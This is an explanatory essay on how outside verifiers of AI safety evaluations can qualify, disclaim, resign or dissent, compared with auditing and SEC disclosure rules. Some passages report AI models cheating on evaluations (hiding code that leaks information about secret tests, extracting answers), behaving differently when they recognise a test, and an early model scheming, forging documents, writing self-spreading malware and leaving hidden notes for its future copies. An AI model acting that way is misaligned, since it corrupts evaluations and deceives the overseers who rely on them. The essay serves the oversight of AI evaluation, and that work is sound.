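# Resignation, noisy withdrawal and public dissent when a verifier cannot attest to an AI evaluation

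## What a verifier attests to, and why a missing attestation is hard to read

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish claims about how dangerous those models are, and several let outsiders check the claims. The outsider usually signs a confidentiality agreement, looks at test results that the public will never see, and gives a conclusion. Sometimes it cannot honestly give the conclusion the company wanted. It can then weaken or withhold its opinion, resign, leave in a way that warns others, or object in public. Company auditors and securities lawyers have faced a similar choice for decades, and most of the terms for these options come from them.

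The *developer* builds the model and makes a claim about it, and the *verifier*, an outside person or body, checks that claim. The *reader* is anyone who has to rely on the result without seeing the evidence, such as a regulator, a customer or a journalist. An *attestation* is the verifier's signed conclusion on whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. Politicians and reporters now often call AI verifiers "auditors", though the word properly refers to people who examine financial statements.

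### A claim just under the line

Larkfield, an invented developer, has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can do a large share of an AI researcher's work. It has set the danger threshold at half of a fixed list of 60 research tasks. In its system card, the document in which a developer publishes safety findings about a model, Larkfield states that its new model, L-4, falls below the threshold, but it gives no score.

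Larkfield has also let a verifier, Petrel, see the confidential results. L-4 solved 24 of the 60 tasks, or 40 percent. On another 12 it produced the right answer by exploiting a bug in the grading software, and Larkfield counted those as failures. L-4 would score 60 percent, which is above the threshold, if those 12 counted as successes, and 50 percent (24 of 48) if they were excluded.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. In its summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) put the figure at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts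 gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

A verifier may have checked only part of the chain from claim to evidence to attestation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes several kinds of verification in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In replication testing, the verifier reruns the developer's tests; Petrel would run the 60 tasks again and see whether it also gets 24. In a methodology review, the verifier judges whether the tests measure the right thing, which for L-4 means whether these 60 tasks resemble AI research. In a holistic review, the verifier examines the reasoning from the results to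 the safety conclusion. If Petrel signs off on the replication alone, it has confirmed the score of 24 but given no view on whether that score makes L-4 safe to release.

The wording of the claim matters just as much. OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR's conclusion two weeks earlier concerned the higher "Critical" threshold. A model can be above High but below Critical, so anyone who took METR's summary as confirmation of OpenAI's claim read too much into it.

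### Three reasons for a missing attestation

Now suppose that Larkfield's system card comes out and nothing from Petrel appears alongside it.

Perhaps the evidence was insufficient. Petrel had five days and received transcripts for only 20 of the tasks, so it could not work out how to treat the 12 disputed ones. It has learned nothing bad about L-4, but it lacks the evidence to judge. This is common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes verifiers who get days rather than weeks, and limited information that they often cannot verify. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test.

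Or perhaps Petrel disagrees. It fixed the bug and reran the 12 tasks, and L-4 solved 9 of them properly. The total is then 33 out of 60, or 55 percent, so the claim is false by Larkfield's own definition.

The remaining possibility is that Petrel reached a conclusion but is not allowed to publish it. That conclusion could be the 55 percent result. It could also be favorable to Larkfield. Perhaps L-4 solved only 2 of the 12 on the rerun, for a total of 26 out of 60, and Petrel agrees with Larkfield, but the company's lawyers do not want anyone discussing the task list. Contracts do give developers this kind of power. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement. It reported changing none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore asked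 readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A contract can block good news as well as bad, but a developer has more reason to block bad news, and how much a reader can infer from that is partly a matter of arithmetic.

A reader who knows that a verifier was unhappy may still confuse insufficient evidence with disagreement. METR distinguished between the two in May 2026, when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. (A risk report covers a company's risks over a period, while a system card covers a model.) Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted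 one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had come in since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

METR judged that the claim was right but the case for it was inadequate, which a simple yes or no could not have conveyed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that the reviewers had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

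### What the reader sees

A reader of Larkfield's system card sees only that it has no attestation. The card looks the same whether Petrel ran out of time, found a false claim, or signed a contract that barred it from speaking, or whether Larkfield never gave any verifier access. A reader who has never heard of Petrel does not know to ask why the attestation is missing.

Asking may not help either, because good confidentiality practice hides the existence of the work as well as its content. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know which developer has supplied a non-public model, and that they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR also lists confirming that it does *not* have access to something among the easy mistakes for staff to avoid. If staff said "no" whenever the answer was no, every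 refusal to answer would mean yes. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a verifier is keeping quiet about its work or was never involved.

Lists of published work have the same limitation. By late 2026 METR had posted 15 model evaluation reports going back to March 2023. It marked 12 as partnerships with a developer and 3, all on Chinese models, as having no company involvement. An evaluation that ended without a report would not appear, and readers could not tell from the list that it was missing.

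An attestation may also be missing because the verifier is still working. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May. METR's *Updates* page dates its two reviews of the August report to 20 October and 5 November. Someone looking for an attestation to that report in September would have found none because METR had not finished.

Financial auditing largely avoids this problem because US law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. If the audit opinion is missing, readers know that one should be there. No such expectation exists yet for AI models.

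### Who examines frontier models in 2026

The field is small. METR focuses on autonomous capabilities and the risk that developers lose control of their systems. It is funded by donations and says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Apollo Research tests for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio for biological risks. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic names both among its outside evaluators in its list of voluntary commitments.

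The consulting firm Accenture is a newer kind of verifier because the developer pays it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Anthropic conceded there that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It also said that pooled or government funding would be better than Anthropic paying the evaluator, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. A month later, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access too.

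Most of this work is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In December the six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

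Some developers summarise outside tests in their system cards, and METR posts its reports and reviews on its website. In October Anthropic said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments there. No common register records who examined which model, when they started, or whether they finished.

### Four responses, from quiet to public

A verifier that cannot give the attestation the developer wants has four main options.

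The verifier can *modify its opinion*. In a qualified opinion, it accepts the claim except on a stated point; in an adverse opinion, it rejects the claim; and in a disclaimer, it gives no conclusion. In all three cases the engagement continues, and the developer may be the only one who sees the opinion.

The verifier can *resign*, which means ending the engagement itself (if the client ends it, that is a dismissal). Outsiders notice only if they already knew about the engagement, and they can't learn the reason from the resignation alone.

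The verifier can make a *noisy withdrawal*, in which it either leaves and tells outsiders that it has left, or *disaffirms* earlier work by stating that it no longer stands behind that work. It does not reveal the confidential reason.

Finally, the verifier can *dissent openly* by telling the public, or an authority with the power to act, which claim it disputes and at least part of its reason.

Each step up gives readers more information and puts more of the developer's secrets at risk. Suppose Petrel has found the 55 percent score. If it gives Larkfield an adverse opinion in private, it discloses nothing confidential and the public learns nothing. If it resigns, a few people who knew of the engagement may wonder why. If it announces that it no longer stands behind anything it has said about L-4, readers know that something went wrong, but not whether the problem was a false safety claim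 or a dispute over access. Petrel can tell them that L-4 crossed the threshold only by dissenting openly, which may break its contract.

Others besides Larkfield benefit when Petrel keeps those confidences. Anthropic argued in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, which is why it shows evaluators more than it publishes. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on. If Petrel discloses too freely, the next developer may show it less or keep it out altogether.

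Saying too little can also be unfair to the developer. Suppose Petrel withdrew only because five days were not enough. A notice of withdrawal that gave no reason could then harm Larkfield as much as if L-4 had scored 55 percent.

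## Before leaving: qualifying, disclaiming or declining the opinion

Company auditors have a set procedure for when they can't sign a clean opinion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets it out in *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705). Many countries adopt the IAASB's standards in their own editions, and Ireland's edition of this one, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705*, dates from May 2026. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 3105*, which works in much the same way. Another IAASB standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised), applies the same types of opinion to claims other than historical accounts, so it is the closest fit for a claim about an AI model.

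### Disagreement or lack of evidence, and how far it spreads

An auditor first works out whether the problem is that it has enough evidence and thinks the accounts are wrong, or that it could not get enough evidence to tell.

The next question is whether the problem is *material*, meaning important enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider not only the amount of money but also how much the item matters to that company and how many other figures it affects.

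Last, the auditor asks whether the problem is *pervasive*. The IAASB counts a problem as pervasive if it reaches beyond specific items in the accounts, if it stays within a few items that make up a substantial proportion of them, or if it concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to readers' understanding. The answers lead to one of three modified opinions:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
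|---|---|---|
| The auditor has the evidence and disagrees | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor still gives a clean opinion if a problem is immaterial. The IAASB also requires a disclaimer when the auditor has enough evidence on each of several uncertainties but can't judge their combined effect. The IAASB describes this case as extremely rare. It may be less rare for AI, where a single claim about risk can depend on what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards would stop it.

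The wording of a qualified opinion has to show whether the auditor disagrees with the accounts or lacks evidence. An auditor who disagrees writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects of" the matter, while one who lacks evidence writes "except for the possible effects of" it. The IAASB and the PCAOB both rule out "subject to" as not clear or forceful enough. ISA 705 also requires the auditor to state the type of opinion in its heading and give the reasons in a separate section.

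Other rules stop auditors from softening bad news. An auditor who believes the accounts contain material errors may not disclaim, because a disclaimer would present a disagreement as a lack of evidence. An auditor who has rejected or disclaimed the accounts as a whole also may not approve parts of them. The PCAOB calls such partial approvals "piecemeal opinions" and objects that they overshadow the main opinion. For the same reason, it tells auditors who disclaim not to list the checks they carried out.

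The PCAOB's treatment of uncertainty about future events matters for AI too, since a claim that a model poses little risk is partly a forecast. The PCAOB doesn't expect auditors to have conclusive evidence about events that haven't happened yet. The auditor judges whether the evidence that exists, or should exist, supports the company's analysis. If it does, a clean opinion is normally right, however uncertain the outcome. But if the company has made an unreasonable estimate or failed to disclose the uncertainty properly, the problem is a disagreement with the company rather than a lack of evidence.

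### When the auditor should walk away

Under the standards, an auditor should usually stay and write a modified opinion. ISA 705 provides for withdrawal when the company itself obstructs the audit, for example by stopping the auditor from observing a stock count.

When management restricts an auditor's access to evidence, the IAASB requires the auditor to first ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must tell the board and look for another way to get the same evidence. If that fails, the next step depends on how much could be wrong. The auditor must qualify the opinion if the missing evidence could hide a material but contained error. If the possible error is pervasive, the auditor must withdraw if this is practicable and legal, and disclaim the opinion if it isn't. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that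 would have led to a modified opinion.

The PCAOB, by contrast, says the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly restricts the audit. The IAASB also allows an auditor who has nearly finished to complete what work it can, publish a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw.

The American order, disclaiming before withdrawing, looks better for an AI verifier because a disclaimer gives reasons in writing. Outsiders learn something from a withdrawal only if someone has to report it. Auditors and their clients sometimes must, but no such rule applies to AI verifiers.

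### Petrel's opinion

Petrel must give an opinion on Larkfield's claim that L-4 falls below the threshold of 30 tasks out of 60. Larkfield counted 24 successes and treated the 12 disputed tasks as failures.

Suppose Petrel reran those 12 and L-4 solved 9, for a total of 33. Petrel now has its evidence and disagrees with the claim, and the error is plainly material because it puts the model on the other side of the threshold. Whether the error is also pervasive depends on what Petrel agreed to give an opinion on. If the opinion covers only the sentence about the threshold, the error reverses that sentence and the opinion is adverse. If it covers the entire system card, including chapters on biological weapons and hacking that Petrel found sound, Larkfield could argue for a qualified opinion that the card is accurate except for the claim about automated research. Petrel could answer that this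 claim is fundamental to a reader's understanding because it determines which safeguards L-4 gets. The standards don't settle that argument. It would be much easier to settle before the work starts, by writing down what the opinion covers.

Now suppose Petrel ran out of time and couldn't resolve the 12 tasks. The true score lies somewhere between 24 and 36, and the threshold is in the middle of that range, so Petrel must disclaim. With only 4 disputed tasks, the score could not have passed 28, and Petrel could have signed the claim without resolving any of them. If Larkfield had also printed the score of 24 in its card, those 4 tasks would still have justified a qualification, "except for the possible effects" on the score. The choice depends on whether the missing evidence could change the answer, and a verifier can often work that out before it has the evidence.

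Petrel had seen transcripts for only 20 tasks. If Larkfield was holding back the other 40, Petrel should ask for them, then go to Larkfield's board, and meanwhile try to rerun the disputed tasks itself. Petrel should consider withdrawing only if all these steps fail.

The remaining possibility was that L-4 solved only 2 tasks on the rerun, for a total of 26, and Larkfield's lawyers blocked publication. Petrel's opinion is then clean, but the grid doesn't cover a clean opinion that can't be published. Auditors assume that their opinion will be published with the accounts. The IAASB even requires an auditor to supply a disclosure that the company wrongly left out, where that is practicable and the law allows it. An AI verifier that did the same would probably breach its contract.

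### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

AI verifiers don't have to use the grid, but it helps in interpreting what they have written. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report is the hardest to place on it. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate but agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

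An auditor in METR's position could have given a clean opinion on the conclusion itself. Under ISA 705, a check that the auditor can't perform doesn't count as a limitation if the auditor can get the evidence from another check. METR had its own test results, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

The report itself fares worse. Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the model had become too capable for most of the company's tests. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. As METR pointed out, someone who chose that answer might have meant 1 percent or 49 percent.

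Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five was the person whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its staff hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey missed part of the danger, because AI that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing anyone.

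METR graded these problems on its own scale. A "minor" issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, a "significant" one creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the key conclusion, and a "critical" one probably overturns it. These grades are close to the auditor's categories of immaterial, material and pervasive. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones, which would correspond to a qualified opinion. But this result depended on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Without that evidence, METR said, it would have asked for much more information, and would have graded some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough.

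METR's scale shows how serious a problem is. One weakness is that, unlike the auditors' grid, it doesn't show whether METR thinks a claim is wrong or merely unproven. A separate column in the review, headed "agreement with claim", partly supplies this information. In it, METR marked "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low, and "agree" on the overall conclusion.

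METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The corrected version drops one significant issue and one minor one, and METR recommends the original. Similarly, the PCAOB requires auditors who change their opinion on earlier accounts to give the date and type of the old opinion and the reasons for the change. Readers of METR's two versions can see what the developer fixed after the verifier objected.

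### A threshold "plausibly" crossed

The next review in the series, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, opens by agreeing that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

METR had far better access this time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers between August and late October. METR also saw the private version of the risk report, which was less confident than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two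 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, use it to define "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy requires capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. This seems to be the threshold METR had in mind, although METR's opening sentence mentions only an early warning threshold.

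METR's opinion on the level of risk was clean. Its opinion on the threshold was qualified. It was not adverse, because METR did not assert that the models had crossed the threshold, and it was not a disclaimer, because METR had plenty of evidence. The qualification could be of two kinds. If the evidence could not settle whether 1.97 was really 2.1, METR was reporting a gap in the evidence. If the problem was that Anthropic's public statement was firmer than its private analysis supported, the PCAOB's rule on poorly disclosed uncertainty would make the qualification a disagreement. The difference between the two versions of the report favours the second reading, though METR's opening sentence is consistent with both.

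"Plausible" is a vague word for such an important threshold, since it could mean a chance of 20 percent or of 60. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted material, read METR's findings for October as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Some of this difference arises because METR's review was about models from July. The rest is hard for an outsider to resolve. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. An auditor has to publish the basis for a qualified opinion, but METR could publish only part of its basis.

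### When the test itself fails

METR issued something close to a true disclaimer in its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

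METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave the 11.3 hours reported earlier, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The figure of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Petrel had a similar problem, but it could fix the bug and run the tasks again.

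METR disclaimed the time-horizon measurement but still gave an opinion on the claim that mattered, that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. This is not the kind of piecemeal opinion the PCAOB forbids, because METR had evidence about the threshold besides the time horizon. But that evidence was benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave weaker support than a working test would have, as METR acknowledged. The danger is that people could easily quote the 11.3-hour figure without the warning, because it comes from the standard method and looks like an ordinary result. Auditors who disclaim an opinion avoid this by not publishing their partial work.

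More disclaimers of this sort seem likely. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to automated research are also getting harder to measure.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical commentary, describes a different failure, in which Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own ends, and a model that knows it is being watched may behave well for that reason alone. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's own finding that the model can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so.

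If the commentary is right, Apollo in effect disclaimed an opinion. The problem was also pervasive, because if a model recognises tests, every test of its behaviour is in doubt, including the developer's own. An outsider could easily take the lack of a result from Apollo to mean that it had found no problem. The commentary objects that Anthropic's system card treated the episode as a procedural footnote. The PCAOB's rules require an auditor to describe the limits of its work in its own report, rather than leave that to a note by the client.

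METR faced the same difficulty with the same model but reached a different conclusion. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment, which checks for harmful tendencies. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

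The two positions are compatible. Apollo was trying to find out how the model behaves, which required working tests. METR was judging an overall argument about risk and could also draw on several weeks of public use without a major incident, though it acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that record. Still, a reader who saw only METR's conclusion would not guess that another verifier had been unable to reach a result.

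### Advice not to deploy

Apollo made the bluntest objection so far about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. It recommended against releasing an early version, either publicly or inside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (May 2025). Apollo had seen the model try to write self-spreading malicious code, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.

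Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its own system card. According to the passages quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, Apollo objected because the model schemed and deceived at such high rates when deception was useful, though it did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Anthropic replied that it had seen similar behaviour internally. It attributed most of the behaviour to the model being far too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that tells a model how to act), a flaw Anthropic had not yet fixed in the version Apollo tested.

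Of the three modified opinions, this is closest to an adverse one, and the objection was clearly serious. It went further than an auditor would, because an adverse opinion rejects a set of accounts but does not tell the company to stop trading. But Apollo was judging a version that Anthropic did not release. When a company corrects its accounts after an adverse opinion, the auditor examines the corrected version and gives a new opinion. A comment quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised Anthropic for admitting the risks at all, but faulted it for not hiring Apollo again to test the final model. Without a second test, readers had to rely on Anthropic's word that the final model was better.

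### No shared scale

The wording in these cases is a poor guide to how strong the objection is. METR's sentence "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" sounds like a rejection, but METR agreed with the conclusion in the same review. Apollo's failure to get any meaningful result on Opus 4.6 was closer to a refusal, but according to the commentary it passed as a technicality. Someone who reads a single document cannot tell a mild reservation from a refusal, because each verifier picks its own words and there is no standard to compare them with. METR's review defines "significant issue" precisely, but a reader has to find the definition first, and another verifier could use the same words for something worse.

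Fixed headings solve this problem in auditing. The IAASB wants modified opinions to look alike so that readers notice when something unusual has happened. A shareholder can recognize an adverse opinion from the heading "Adverse Opinion" without knowing the auditor's habits.

The headings would be easy to borrow, but auditors also measure every company against accounting rules that the company did not write. AI developers write their own thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since its previous report. Readers therefore can't treat METR's May and November reviews as measurements against the same standard, even though both cover the same section of Anthropic's reports.

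Verifiers have begun to disclose some of the limits of their work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with a note that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". This tells readers how far the reviewers looked, but an auditor would have to be more specific, because the PCAOB allows a clean opinion on a narrow job done with full access but not on a full job done with too little.

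## Resigning where the law requires an explanation: the rules for company auditors

An auditor of a company listed in the United States has fewer options than the auditing standards suggest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires these companies to file audited accounts. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), accounts with an adverse opinion, a disclaimer or an "except for" qualification don't meet the requirement. The SEC's staff may waive a qualification in rare cases, if the company asks before it files. Otherwise they treat the annual report as late, which can prevent the company from using some of the SEC's simpler forms for issuing shares. The main exception is that the SEC accepts an audit report that raises doubt about whether the company can stay in business, as long as the company prominently discloses its difficulties.

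A company that faces a modified opinion therefore has a strong reason to correct its accounts or find another auditor, and an auditor that won't give way may well end up leaving. But companies also change auditors for innocent reasons. The law firm Perkins Coie (2023) lists irreconcilable disagreement as one cause and a company's wish to preserve the appearance of independence by hiring a new firm as another. US law gives investors a way to tell these cases apart by requiring the company to explain the change.

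### A resignation on Monday, 2 March

Suppose an auditor resigns from a listed US company on Monday, 2 March 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had told the audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, that it no longer believed what managers were saying about sales in one region. The managers thought the auditor was being unreasonable.

The company has four business days to announce the resignation, so it must do so by Friday. It files a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports, and discloses the resignation under Item 4.01, which covers changes of auditor. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a law firm's checklist, says a company can't wait for its annual report, even if that report is due within days. Resigning at the weekend also gains little time. Under the instructions in the SEC's *Form 8-K*, Monday counts as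 the first day after a Saturday resignation, so the deadline would be Thursday.

The deadline used to be five business days. In 2002 the SEC proposed cutting it to two, but it settled on four, according to its *Final Rule* on the form.

By the day it files, the company must also give the auditor a copy of its statement and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees. If the letter isn't ready, the company files without it and adds it later. *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings*, a guide to the form, sets out a limit of ten business days after the first filing, which in this example is Friday, 20 March. Anyone can then read the company's account and the auditor's reply on the SEC's website, less than three weeks after the resignation.

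A company that ignored these rules might not keep the resignation quiet for long, because the PCAOB requires an audit firm to report its own departure within 30 days if the company has failed to announce it. The firm does so on the form described in PCAOB's *Form 3 Reportable Events*. By 2003, auditors' professional body already required them to write to both the client and the SEC's chief accountant. The SEC's inspector general described that duty in a memo on whether the agency was receiving and reviewing companies' reports on time (Stachnik (2003), in *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants*).

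The law firm Sidley warns that losing an auditor may also cause a company to breach its stock exchange's listing standards or default on its debts. It advises companies to prepare for questions from investors and creditors.

### What the company has to disclose

Item 304 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for what companies disclose outside their accounts, sets out what the announcement must contain. It covers the two most recent financial years and the period since, which SEC staff count up to the day the auditor leaves. For a company whose financial year ends in December, the March announcement would cover the period from the start of 2024.

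The company first states whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for reappointment or was dismissed, and whether the board or audit committee recommended or approved the change. It then reports any adverse, disclaimed or qualified opinion on either year's accounts and the reason for it. Because the SEC rejects most such opinions, this disclosure is most likely to concern doubts about the company's survival.

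The company must also report disagreements, which Item 304 defines broadly. The two sides need not have argued. A difference of opinion about accounting, disclosure or audit procedure counts if the auditor would have mentioned it in its audit opinion had the company not resolved it. The company must report the disagreement even if it eventually accepted the auditor's view. It can leave out an early misunderstanding that disappeared once both sides had the facts.

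The company must also say whether the audit committee discussed each disagreement with the departing auditor, and whether the company has allowed that auditor to answer the new auditor's questions fully. If it has imposed limits, it must describe and justify them. If the company consulted the new auditor about the disputed issue before hiring them, it must disclose the consultation, and the new auditor gets a chance to comment. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly seek a more favorable opinion from another auditor.

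The last category is the *reportable event*, a serious warning from the auditor that may never have turned into a disagreement. Item 304 lists four kinds:

- The auditor told the company that it lacked the internal controls needed to produce reliable accounts.
- The auditor told the company that it could no longer rely on management's statements, or did not want to be associated with management's accounts.
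- The auditor said that it needed to expand the audit significantly, or had found information that might undermine the accounts or its trust in management if it looked further, and it left without doing that work.
- The auditor said that it had found information that did undermine past or current accounts, and it left before the company had resolved the matter to its satisfaction.

In the March example, the auditor's complaint about the sales figures is the second kind. The managers must report it even if they believe it was wrong. It is much easier to establish whether the auditor gave a warning than whether the warning was justified, so the company and the auditor have less to argue about.

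A drawback is that a concern the auditor never raised with the company isn't reportable. So an auditor that wants outsiders to learn of its concern has to tell the company before resigning, preferably in writing.

Item 304 would also separate two of Petrel's possible reasons for not attesting to Larkfield's claim. Running out of time would fall under the third heading, and finding that the model was over the threshold would fall under the fourth.

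But Item 304 doesn't require a general explanation of why the auditor left. A resignation over a low fee, or over unease the auditor couldn't explain, would fall under none of the four headings.

### How the auditor can answer in public

Auditors owe their clients confidentiality, and an auditor that published its reasons for resigning on its own initiative could be in serious trouble. The SEC's rules avoid this by requiring the company to speak first. The company must tell investors what happened, in its own words, and then ask the auditor to respond to that public statement in a letter addressed to the SEC. The auditor therefore doesn't have to decide alone whether to break a confidence.

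Suppose the company in the March example announces that the auditor resigned and that there were no disagreements or reportable events. If the auditor disagrees with this announcement, it has to identify in a letter the statements it thinks are wrong and explain why. Here, the auditor would write that it told the audit committee in February that it could no longer rely on management's statements about sales. The company then has to file the letter with the SEC as an exhibit to its own announcement.

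A company that expects this has good reason to be accurate from the start. Even a letter in which the auditor agrees with everything is useful to investors, because the auditor could have objected.

The auditor can decline to write, in which case the SEC staff expect the company to say so in its filing. Readers then know that the auditor was asked and didn't answer.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The auditor only has to respond to what the company wrote, so if the company's statement is brief but correct, the auditor can agree with it and add nothing. The company's version can also be the only one available for up to two weeks, and investors may have made up their minds by the time the auditor's letter arrives.

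These rules may change. DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026) reports that in January the SEC announced a review of all of Regulation S-K, because its chairman thinks companies disclose too much information that doesn't matter to investors. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, reports that later in the year the SEC sent the White House a draft proposal to reduce disclosure for all companies. The association's summary focuses on executive pay, and it is unclear whether the proposal affects Item 304.

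### Illegal acts: the SEC hears within two business days

Investors receive Item 304 disclosures after the auditor has left. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies when an auditor finds signs that the company has broken the law, and it can bring in the SEC while the auditor is still in place.

The auditor first works out whether an illegal act has probably taken place, then tells the right level of management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. If the company then deals with the problem, the auditor doesn't have to report it to the SEC under this section.

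The auditor must also report its conclusions directly to the board as soon as practicable if three conditions hold: the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts; senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and the board has not made it do so; and this failure is serious enough that the auditor reasonably expects to modify its opinion or resign.

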